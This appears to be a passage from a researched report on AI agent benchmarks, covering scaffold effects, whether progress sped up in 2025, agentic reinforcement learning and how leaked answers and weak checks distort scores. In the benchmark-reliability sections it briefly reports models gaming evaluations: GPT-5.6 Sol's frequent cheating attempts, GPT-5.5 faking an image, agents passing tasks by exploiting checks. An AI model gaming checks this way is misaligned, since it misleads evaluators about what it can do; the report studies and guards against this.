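Average scores across all ten settings are close, at 33.4% in SeeAct and 32.2% in Browser Use, but individual models scored up to 13 points higher in SeeAct or up to 10 points higher in Browser Use. OpenAI's reasoning models all did better in SeeAct, while the Claude models all did better in Browser Use. GPT-5 has the highest score in SeeAct but trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet by six points in Browser Use.

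Changing the scaffold doesn't always change how models rank. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from a single leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a specialised scaffold, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 completed 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Claude kept its 22-point lead.

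Kapoor and colleagues also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs where they tested it. On AssistantBench, o4-mini scored 28.05% with low effort and 23.84% with high effort. So a model's settings can lower its score even when the model and scaffold stay the same.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used these data and 13 other benchmarks to estimate how reliably agent tests rank models. Its measure is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the agents or models being ranked. This was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, depending on the benchmark.

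The formula for models explains why adding tasks doesn't solve this. With *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds, the reliability is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(model × scaffold)/*n*ₐ + σ²(rest)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ)]

where each σ² is a variance. More tasks shrink the terms that contain *n*ᵢ, but the model-scaffold term shrinks only if someone tests more scaffolds. If that interaction varies as much as the models do and the test uses two scaffolds, the reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks there are. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Most benchmarks in the leaderboard's data have only two scaffolds.

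A strong model will usually beat a much weaker one in any reasonable scaffold, but the order of two closely matched models often depends on the scaffold. Starace cites an analysis by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold shifted the scores but largely preserved the models' order.

### Memory and skill modules for web agents

Some scaffolds let an agent learn from its earlier tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues tested three such modules on 655 WebArena tasks. Agent Workflow Memory records the steps of successful runs, Agent Skill Induction turns them into reusable Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from both successes and failures. Each module uses extra model calls to write and retrieve this material, and the retrieved text lengthens every later prompt.

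To test whether the extra computation was worth it, Hajimiri and colleagues gave a plain agent 15 steps instead of the modules' 10. They also removed duplicate text from the accessibility tree to save tokens. These are average success rates over three runs:

| Model | Plain agent | Workflow memory | Python skills | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
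| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 38.0% | 40.2% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.7% | 27.0% | 29.0% | 24.6% |

The plain agent did best with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash it used about 74,000 tokens per task, while the modules used 83,000 to 107,000.

Even without extra steps, the plain agent did slightly better than the best module. With Gemini 3 Flash, 10 steps and the full accessibility tree, it completed 41.4% of the tasks. Five more steps raised this to 45.4%, so most of its advantage over the modules came from the longer runs.

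The Python skills failed partly because they refer to page elements by number. If the first click in a function reloads the page, the numbers change and the next click may hit the wrong element. A plain agent reads the new page before each action, so it avoids this mistake.

The study covers a limited range of agents and tasks. It used mostly small or cheap models and matched budgets only approximately, by number of steps. WebArena tasks are largely independent, so memories from one task have little chance to help with another. On 33 types of office task in ServiceNow's own software, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both scored 55.56%. The results also don't apply to skills that an agent builds once before deployment and then uses many times.

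### Do better models absorb their scaffolds?

Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the planning and navigation skills that older scaffolds supplied. If so, scaffolds should matter less with each generation of models.

Coding benchmarks support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives SWE-bench scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across six scaffolds, and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 across three. The second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models, which may explain part of the narrowing. But with Opus 4.5 alone, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, less than a percentage point below a far more elaborate one.

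*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a similar result for three open-weight models, each tested in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. One model, Inkling, still scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The choice of scaffold had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. All three scaffolds let the models run commands, so the test doesn't show what happens when a scaffold lacks an essential tool.

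On OSWorld-Verified, single models soon caught up with scaffolded systems. Agent S2.5 set a record of 56.0% in July 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed it on its own three months later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took five months to pass Agent S3's 69.9%. Claude Fable 5 took just over two months to pass the 83.6% that Pointer Agent reached in May 2026. By August 2026, single models had passed every scaffolded record except the latest, 90.2%. These intervals depend on when each result was added to the list, and some models had been released weeks earlier.

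Most of the evidence that the gap persists comes from harder or longer tasks. In Starace's Level 2 results, the gap does not shrink steadily as models become more capable, at least among the Claude models. The manager and auditor in *LongHorizon-Harness* added 5.5 to 28.9 points on OSWorld 2.0 and WeaveBench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that three models' scores on customer-service tasks varied by 20 to 27 points across four scaffolds, but it used only 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, so the largest difference was four tasks.

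Both claims can be true because scaffolds do different jobs. Developers have trained models to click accurately, plan and navigate websites, so scaffolds that supply only these skills have lost most of their value. Extra attempts, tools and independent checks of finished work are harder to replace through training. Choosing among ten attempts helped Claude Opus 4.5 almost as much as it helped GPT-5, and a separate auditor still raised scores for 2026 models.

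Scaffolds therefore explain much of the best systems' lead at any one time, but less of the rise over two years. The best OSWorld score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 90.2% in July 2026, and a single model in a simple loop had reached 86.0% by August. At most about four of the 78 points still depended on a scaffold. Larger step budgets and repaired tasks also contributed to the rise. The same estimate isn't possible for WebArena because few people have run the strongest models alone on it.

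## Did progress speed up in 2025?

Agents improved quickly in 2025, but it's unclear whether they improved faster than in 2024. On OSWorld, progress sped up slightly for the best single models but not for the best systems overall. Broader measures from METR and Epoch AI show a speed-up, but it probably began in 2024. Training models to operate computers clearly raised their scores, although training on recordings of people at work seems to have contributed more than reinforcement learning until about mid-2025.

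### What the claim says

The claim that progress sped up in 2025 usually rests on two changes in how developers train models. The first is the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The second is agentic reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deep research, launched in February 2025, was an early product trained this way.

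If these changes made agents improve faster, the log-odds of success on the same tasks, with the same step budget, should have risen faster after the start of 2025 than before on most benchmarks. Models with the new training should also have beaten similar models without it. The claim would look weak if the rate of improvement stayed the same, if the speed-up began well before 2025, or if other kinds of training raised scores just as much.

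Faster gains in percentage points don't by themselves show that progress sped up, because steady progress in log-odds produces the largest point gains in the middle of the scale. If log-odds rise by 0.15 a month, a score of 12% gains about 1.6 points a month, a score of 50% about 3.8 and a score of 90% about 1.4. Scores on several benchmarks that opened in 2023 and 2024 reached the middle of the scale in 2025, so progress on them would have seemed to speed up even if the rate in log-odds was constant.

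### The calculation for OSWorld

OSWorld is the best benchmark for testing the claim because its scores run from April 2024 to the summer of 2026. The table splits that period in 2025 and dates single models by their release.

| | Start | Middle | End | Log-odds a month, first period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | GPT-4, 12.24%, April 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9%, May 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0%, June 2026 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
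| Best system of any kind | GPT-4, 12.24%, April 2024 | CoACT-1, 60.8%, August 2025 | Intelligence Indeed Agent, 90.2%, July 2026 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For single models, the log-odds rose by 1.72 in the first 13.4 months and by 2.06 in the next 12.6, so the rate increased by about a quarter. For the best systems, they rose by 2.41 in 15.8 months and then by 1.78 in 11.7 months, so the rate didn't change.

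But the two periods don't measure the same thing. The first runs across the task repairs of July 2025, and GPT-4 had 15 steps per task and read the accessibility tree, while Claude Sonnet 4 had 50 steps and worked from screenshots. Yutori's copy of the verified results makes it possible to try other comparisons for single models:

| Comparison | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.13 | 0.16 |
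| Dated by when the results joined the verified list | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Equal step budgets within each period (15, then 100) | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| The same, starting from the best screenshot-only score of 2024 (5.80%) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o (about 5%, May 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (35.6%, February 2025), then to Claude Fable 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Depending on the comparison, the rate of progress nearly doubled, barely changed or fell by more than a third. Only the last row splits the series near the start of 2025, the time of the claimed change. That row mixes step budgets, but even at 15 steps, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1%, the first rate would be 0.21. The fastest gains therefore came between May 2024 and February 2025, the period in which Anthropic began to release models that it had trained to use a computer.

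The repairs to the tasks add more uncertainty. If the repairs made the benchmark easier, the first-period rates are too high and the case for a speed-up is stronger. But older models scored low on the repaired tasks, which suggests that the effect was small.

### Other agent benchmarks

The same calculation gives mixed results elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Earlier period | Log-odds a month | Later period | Log-odds a month |
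|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 to February 2025 | 0.12 | February 2025 to February 2026 | 0.04 |
| GAIA | November 2023 to January 2025 | 0.12 to 0.21 | January 2025 to June 2026 | 0.16 |
| AndroidWorld | May 2024 to January 2025 | 0.09 | January to September 2025 | 0.19 |

Progress clearly sped up only on AndroidWorld, where the systems that set records in 2025 included small models trained on the benchmark's apps. Progress slowed on WebArena, and whether it sped up on GAIA depends on which 2023 score the series starts from.

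Command-line tests give better evidence that the models themselves began to improve as agents. Three versions of GPT-4 from June 2023 to April 2024, run in a simple loop, completed about the same share of AgentBench's shell tasks. From August 2025 to April 2026, models in a fixed scaffold gained 0.18 a month on Terminal-Bench 2.0. No benchmark covers the period between, so the improvement could have begun in 2024 or 2025.

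### METR's time horizons

METR's series goes back to 2019, further than any agent benchmark. Its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it says little about clicking through websites, but it covers the years in question with one method. METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a skilled person needs:

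*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The task length at which it succeeds with probability *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time was about 70 minutes. These figures imply that *β* is about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 66% chance on a four-hour task. The horizon describes how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work independently, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limitations.

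In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated how long the horizon takes to double:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 197-day figure still uses old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, the 95% confidence interval is 107 to 161 days, but METR gives no interval for models since 2024.

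Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's new tasks, the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes growth look faster. But the speed-up also appeared on the old tasks, and METR's software change at the same time had little effect.

The doubling times don't reveal when growth sped up, because each period contains the next. The estimates for individual models are more useful:

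| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes | Confidence interval | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 | Almost no growth |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3 to 10 | About 400 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 | About 80 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 | About 113 days |

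Growth sped up between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before most of 2025, and then continued at a similar or slightly slower pace. METR's note on limitations reports a sixfold increase over the nine months to January 2026, or a doubling about every 106 days, which is consistent with the last row.

The intervals are too wide to tell whether progress sped up in 2025. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 32 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the last two doubling times become 107 and 82 days, and progress did speed up. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues more generally that the chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Its example is that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly stronger model from June 2024, overlap substantially.

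### The March 2026 correction and the task ceiling

METR found a mistake in its curve fitting in early 2026. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, reports that removing the penalty on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

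A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the faster rate. Even if it applied in full to the newest model and not at all to the oldest, the doubling time since 2024 would rise only from 89 days to a little over 90, so the mistake doesn't explain the speed-up.

Other choices matter more for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. The same post recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in several ways:

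| Choice | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | About 7.6 hours, very uncertain |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though its record improves. With the standard method, a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, so it extends too far toward long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

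From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about 97 days with all tasks and 122 days with only the private ones. The difference comes mostly from RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. A handful of tasks can therefore determine whether progress seems to have sped up.

The task set also has only 31 tasks, out of 228, that take a person eight hours or more. METR has actual human times for just five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring of 2026. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than for any public model it had tested in its standard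 scaffold (METR, 2026). The series is therefore a poor guide to whether progress sped up in 2026.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update for METR with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

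Longer horizons on METR's tasks don't necessarily mean the same gain in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses its own models. The length of real task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

### Epoch AI's and Anthropic's indexes

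Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale and covers much more than agent tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The data run to December 2025.

The change comes several months before o1-preview and almost a year before deep research. The date is approximate because only a few models set records each year, but the index shows no sign of another jump in 2025. A later Epoch AI page, with data to September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

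Anthropic's internal data suggest that progress sped up later, at least at that company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's records and unreleased models from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

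METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If METR is right, the recent speed-up came mainly from AI tools making research faster, which is a different cause from the one in the claim about 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also notes that the index may overstate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The faster trend appears once unreleased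 models are included.

### How agentic reinforcement learning works

Any case for training as the cause has to explain how it improves an agent. *Qwen-CUA* describes the process for desktop software in unusual detail:

1. The team prepares tasks. Each has an instruction, a fixed starting state, such as a desktop with certain files and messages, and a script that can check the result. In some tasks, a simulated user holds information that the agent gets only by asking. Long tasks consist of several phases, and the saved end of one phase becomes the start of the next.
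2. The current model attempts each task several times. The Qwen team could run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once.
3. The script inspects the final state of each attempt and gives it a reward *r* between 0 and 1.
4. The software compares each attempt with the others on the same task by calculating *A* = (*r* − *r̄*)/(*s* + *δ*), where *r̄* is the average reward, *s* is the standard deviation and *δ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
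5. Training makes everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive *A* more likely and everything it wrote in attempts with a negative *A* less likely. A damping function weakens the update for outputs whose probability has already shifted a lot.
6. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If a model tries a task four times and succeeds once, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt then gets an *A* of about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6.

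Training gives a reward only at the end of an attempt, so every action in it gets the same credit. If an attempt with 40 sensible clicks and one bad one fails, training discourages all 41. Over many attempts these errors average out, because sensible clicks also appear in successful attempts. The method therefore needs many attempts, and each one takes as long as using the software does.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and one with a 5% chance of success per attempt has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Developers therefore usually train a model on demonstrations first. Once it succeeds often enough, reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the result, and the model can discover methods that nobody demonstrated.

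### How much each kind of training added

With Yutori's list, we can compare models before and after some kinds of training. All of these OSWorld-Verified scores come from runs of up to 100 steps, except that the step limits for GPT-4o and the two Qwen models in the last row are uncertain.

| What changed | Before | After | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on recordings of people: Qwen2.5-VL-72B to OpenCUA-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | 2.7 |
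| The same: Qwen2.5-VL-32B to OpenCUA-32B | 3.9% | 34.8% | 2.6 |
| General reasoning: GPT-4o to o3 | about 5% | 23.0% | 1.7 |
| A newer version with reinforcement learning over many steps: UI-TARS (July 2025) to UI-TARS-2 | 41.8% | 53.1% | 0.5 |
| New demonstrations, wider range of software and reinforcement learning: Qwen3.7 to Qwen-CUA | 73.3% | 86.2% | 0.8 |

OpenCUA is a family of open models trained mainly on recordings of people using computers. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the gain equals about 17 months of progress at the recent rate for single models. This supports the XLANG Lab's July 2025 conclusion that UI-TARS and OpenCUA succeeded primarily because of large amounts of recorded human work, though the lab has a stake in that conclusion because it helped build OpenCUA.

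The comparison favours recordings in one respect, because they came first. A model that starts at 5% has many simple skills to learn, such as clicking accurately, and the same effort might add less at 40%. Recordings also helped less in another case, where Moonshot AI's small Kimi-VL scored 10.3% and the OpenCUA model built on it scored 17.7%.

Developers applied reinforcement learning to models that already scored higher. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 scored 11 points higher than the version from two months earlier, but the list doesn't include what else the developers changed. In the last round of Qwen-CUA's training, reinforcement learning raised the score on separate tasks by 3.6 points at its peak, but the gain had shrunk to 2.8 points by the end of the run.

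The small gain in that final round may understate the total effect. The Qwen team repeated the process several times, each time refreshing the demonstrations with attempts by stronger models. Earlier reinforcement learning may have improved some of those models. The team warns against treating the rise between versions as a controlled experiment, since the data and tasks changed every time.

Reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains in small models trained for one benchmark, such as AutoGLM-Mobile on AndroidWorld, though that model's training also began with demonstrations. The evidence so far is consistent with models learning the basics from demonstrations and then becoming more reliable through reinforcement learning.

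### What o3 shows about reasoning

The XLANG Lab noted that o3 outperformed GPT-4o without specific training in using a computer, and concluded that better general training and reasoning can improve computer-use agents by themselves. This supports the part of the claim about reasoning models and suggests that agents could improve without reinforcement learning on desktop tasks.

But o3's gain depended on a large step budget. With 15 steps, it scored a third as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to use computers. o3 could use a browser and run Python in other products, so OpenAI had presumably trained it on some kinds of tool use. Its score therefore doesn't measure reasoning alone.

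*Qwen-CUA* provides separate evidence on whether longer reasoning explains recent gains. Qwen-CUA generated about 3,600 tokens per OSWorld task and scored 86.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0% with about as many tokens and 83.3% with nearly 22,000, so generating six times as many tokens added about three points. Qwen-CUA's lead over older models must come mostly from what it learned in training.

Models' strengths and weaknesses in METR's November update also point towards reinforcement learning. Models do best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because the results are hard to check. But the same pattern would appear if developers had more training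 data for code and mathematics.

### Other explanations

More effort by developers would explain why scores on AndroidWorld and OSWorld kept rising while gains on WebArena slowed. Before October 2024, no leading developer sold a model for operating a desktop. By 2026, the Qwen team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors for training one. The effect of this effort is hard to separate from that of the training methods, however, because reinforcement learning is one of the main things the extra money paid for.

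Better scaffolds explain many individual records but not a speed-up. If they had caused one, progress should have sped up more for the best systems of any kind than for single models. On OSWorld, it sped up more for single models, which nearly caught up.

The same gain in log-odds adds more percentage points in the middle of the scale than near either end, which explains some but not all of the apparent speed-up. The best single models on OSWorld gained 28 percentage points a year in the first period and 40 in the second, an increase of about 40%. In log-odds, their yearly gain rose by about a quarter. For the best systems, the gain fell from 37 to 30 points a year while the log-odds rate stayed the same, because the scores were approaching the ceiling.

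**An earlier turning point** is the explanation with the most support. METR's horizons, Epoch AI's index and the single-model scores on OSWorld all rose fastest, or began to rise faster, at some point between spring 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models could still be the cause, since o1-preview came out in that window. Agentic reinforcement learning probably came too late to start the speed-up but may have helped sustain it.

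A speed-up that came from reinforcement learning might also be temporary. Developers could increase this kind of training many times over within a year or two while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. Progress would then slow in 2026 or 2027, but Epoch AI's index was still rising at about 16 points a year in September 2026.

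## Can the scores be trusted? Leaked answers, weak checks and repeatability

Leaked answers, weak checks and lucky runs can all make agents look better than they are. Published audits suggest that these errors explain little of the rise in scores since 2023, though they provide little evidence of how many recorded successes are false. Checks that reject correct work are better documented. They hide progress until someone repairs the benchmark, when scores can rise at once by as much as several months of progress.

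### How an error changes the measured rate

Suppose a check rejects one correct run in ten. An agent that completes 20% of the tasks then scores 18%, and a later agent that completes 90% scores 81%. The true log-odds of success rose by 3.58, but the log-odds calculated from the scores rose by only 2.97, so progress looks 17% slower than it was.

Repairing the check causes the opposite error over short periods, because it makes progress look faster than it was. The score of an agent that completes 80% of the tasks rises from 72% to 80%, although the agent has not changed. That is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the 0.18 a month that models gained on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

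Tasks that an agent can pass without doing the work raise scores, but they don't necessarily make progress look faster. If every agent passes 5% of the tasks this way, one that completes 10% of the others scores 14.5%, and one that completes 90% of the others scores 90.5%. The difference between the two agents in log-odds is then 4.03, down from 4.39 without those passes, because they raise weak agents' scores most. They make progress look too fast only when later agents pass more tasks this way. The same applies to leaked answers.

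### Leaked answers

Answers can leak before a test when developers tune an agent on public questions or a model sees them in training. GAIA's 165 validation questions have public answers, but there is little evidence on how much this raises scores. The agent Omne scored 5.5 points higher on these public questions than on the private ones, with a standard error of about 4.8 points on the difference. The GAIA scores above 90% come from the private questions, so the public answers can't have produced them directly.

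Test tasks can also leak through the scaffold. In December 2025, Princeton's team removed all results for one scaffold from its leaderboard for τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. According to the *TAU-bench Airline* page, the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

Agents that browse the web can also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of leak: search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, pages containing the question's wording, and pages containing both the question and its answer. A language model judged whether a page gave the answer away. On one human-labelled set of questions, it caught 83.3% of the pages that did and raised no false alarms.

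Wang and colleagues tested medical questions, not GAIA or BrowseComp. These are the results for Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, where some of the team work:

| Question set | Published | Questions | Agent found the answer online | Score without web search | Score with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
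| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2021 | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 2025 | 149 | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

On MedXpertQA, web search added 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to only 1% of the questions, so nearly all of the gain came from ordinary research. On MedMCQA, web search added 15 points, and leaks could explain about 6 of them. That estimate assumes that, without the leaks, the agent would have done as well on the leaked questions as it did overall without the web.

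Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, but the evidence for this figure is weak. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where its searches never led to benchmark material (20.8%). The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. The comparison also assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA, the agent did worse on the questions where its searches led to benchmark material.

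Anthropic has published corrections to its own BrowseComp scores. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, better detection found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Counting them as wrong lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine more such questions, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. These corrections cover only cases that the company's earlier detection had missed, but each is under one point, compared with a rise of almost 39 points in the best BrowseComp score over a year.

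Even these corrections may be too large, because the models could often find the answers without the leaks. When several agents worked together, the new detection flagged 11 questions for each model. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, Opus still answered eight correctly and Sonnet five.

Leaks probably make agents' improvement look slightly faster than it is, because copies of a benchmark spread as it ages and newer agents search more thoroughly. Developers can block known pages, as OpenAI did for GAIA, but a blocklist works only for leaks that someone has found. Using a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does, cuts off web access entirely but no longer tests how well an agent searches the web. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing search records, so that outsiders can look for leaks, and using private or newly generated questions.

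### Passing without doing the work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Completing a task must require the ability the benchmark is meant to test, and the check must pass every run that completed the task and no others. Shortcuts and impossible tasks violate the first condition, and poor grading violates the second.

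Some checks are too lenient because their designers overlooked something. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. Epoch AI found a similar gap in the original OSWorld, where a check accepted any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom.

Models also exploit weak checks. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 faked a bathroom image that it should have produced from its own 3D model.

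The best count of exploitable tasks comes from *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), an audit of 639 tasks that contributors submitted for Terminal-Bench 3.0. Of these, 125 were never passed honestly by any agent, but agents could pass four of the 125 by exploiting the check. Those four tasks are under 1% of the submissions, but the count leaves out tasks that agents could pass either honestly or by exploiting the check. It is also weak evidence about the 74 released tasks, which went through further review.

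No comparable count exists for the main record scores. Most audits of web and desktop benchmarks reviewed only runs that the checks had failed, so they couldn't find false passes. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because false passes are the error most likely to make progress look too fast. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the check accepts, so newer models may have become better at exploiting checks as well as at doing the tasks.

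Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent in one container and the tests in another. At the end of a run, the software copies only the agent's output files to the second container, so the agent can't tamper with the tests. The Terminal-Bench team can also regrade the saved files if it later corrects a check. Before accepting a task, the team tries it with the reference solution, ordinary agents and an agent that tries to cheat.

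Agents in Terminal-Bench 3.0 can use the open internet, but the team tells them not to look for solutions there and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective". An instruction is still a weaker safeguard than a separate container, because it works only if the agent obeys it.

### Correct work that fails

Successful runs that were wrongly marked as failures are easier to find, because a reviewer only has to reread the failures. Dong and colleagues examined 150 failed runs from five web and desktop benchmarks and judged that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 16 of those 23 runs the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken.

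| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Correct work rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

These verdicts are uncertain. Two language models judged all 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74. Two groups of people then reviewed the disputed runs and 30 others.

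Of 57 OSWorld failures, 8 were really correct work. If that share is typical, an agent that scores 60% completes about 66% of the tasks. But the share varies with how many tasks an agent completes. If a check rejects one correct run in ten, an agent that completes 20% of the tasks has 2% of its failures recorded wrongly, while an agent that completes 90% has 47% recorded wrongly. Faulty checks therefore matter most on benchmarks close to saturation.

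Tasks on live websites also degrade over time. In one AssistantBench run, one search engine returned an error and the next blocked the agent with a robot check. An agent tested in 2026 may therefore face a harder version of a task than one tested in 2024.

Repairs to a benchmark then make progress look too fast. Scores rose by an average of 4.8 points when the Terminal-Bench team repaired version 2.0, and the WebArena-Verified audit also changed how runs pass and fail. Albayaydh and colleagues argue that interpreting agents' progress requires separating real gains from corrected measurement errors. The cleanest way to do this is to run the same agents on both versions, as Snorkel AI did for Terminal-Bench.

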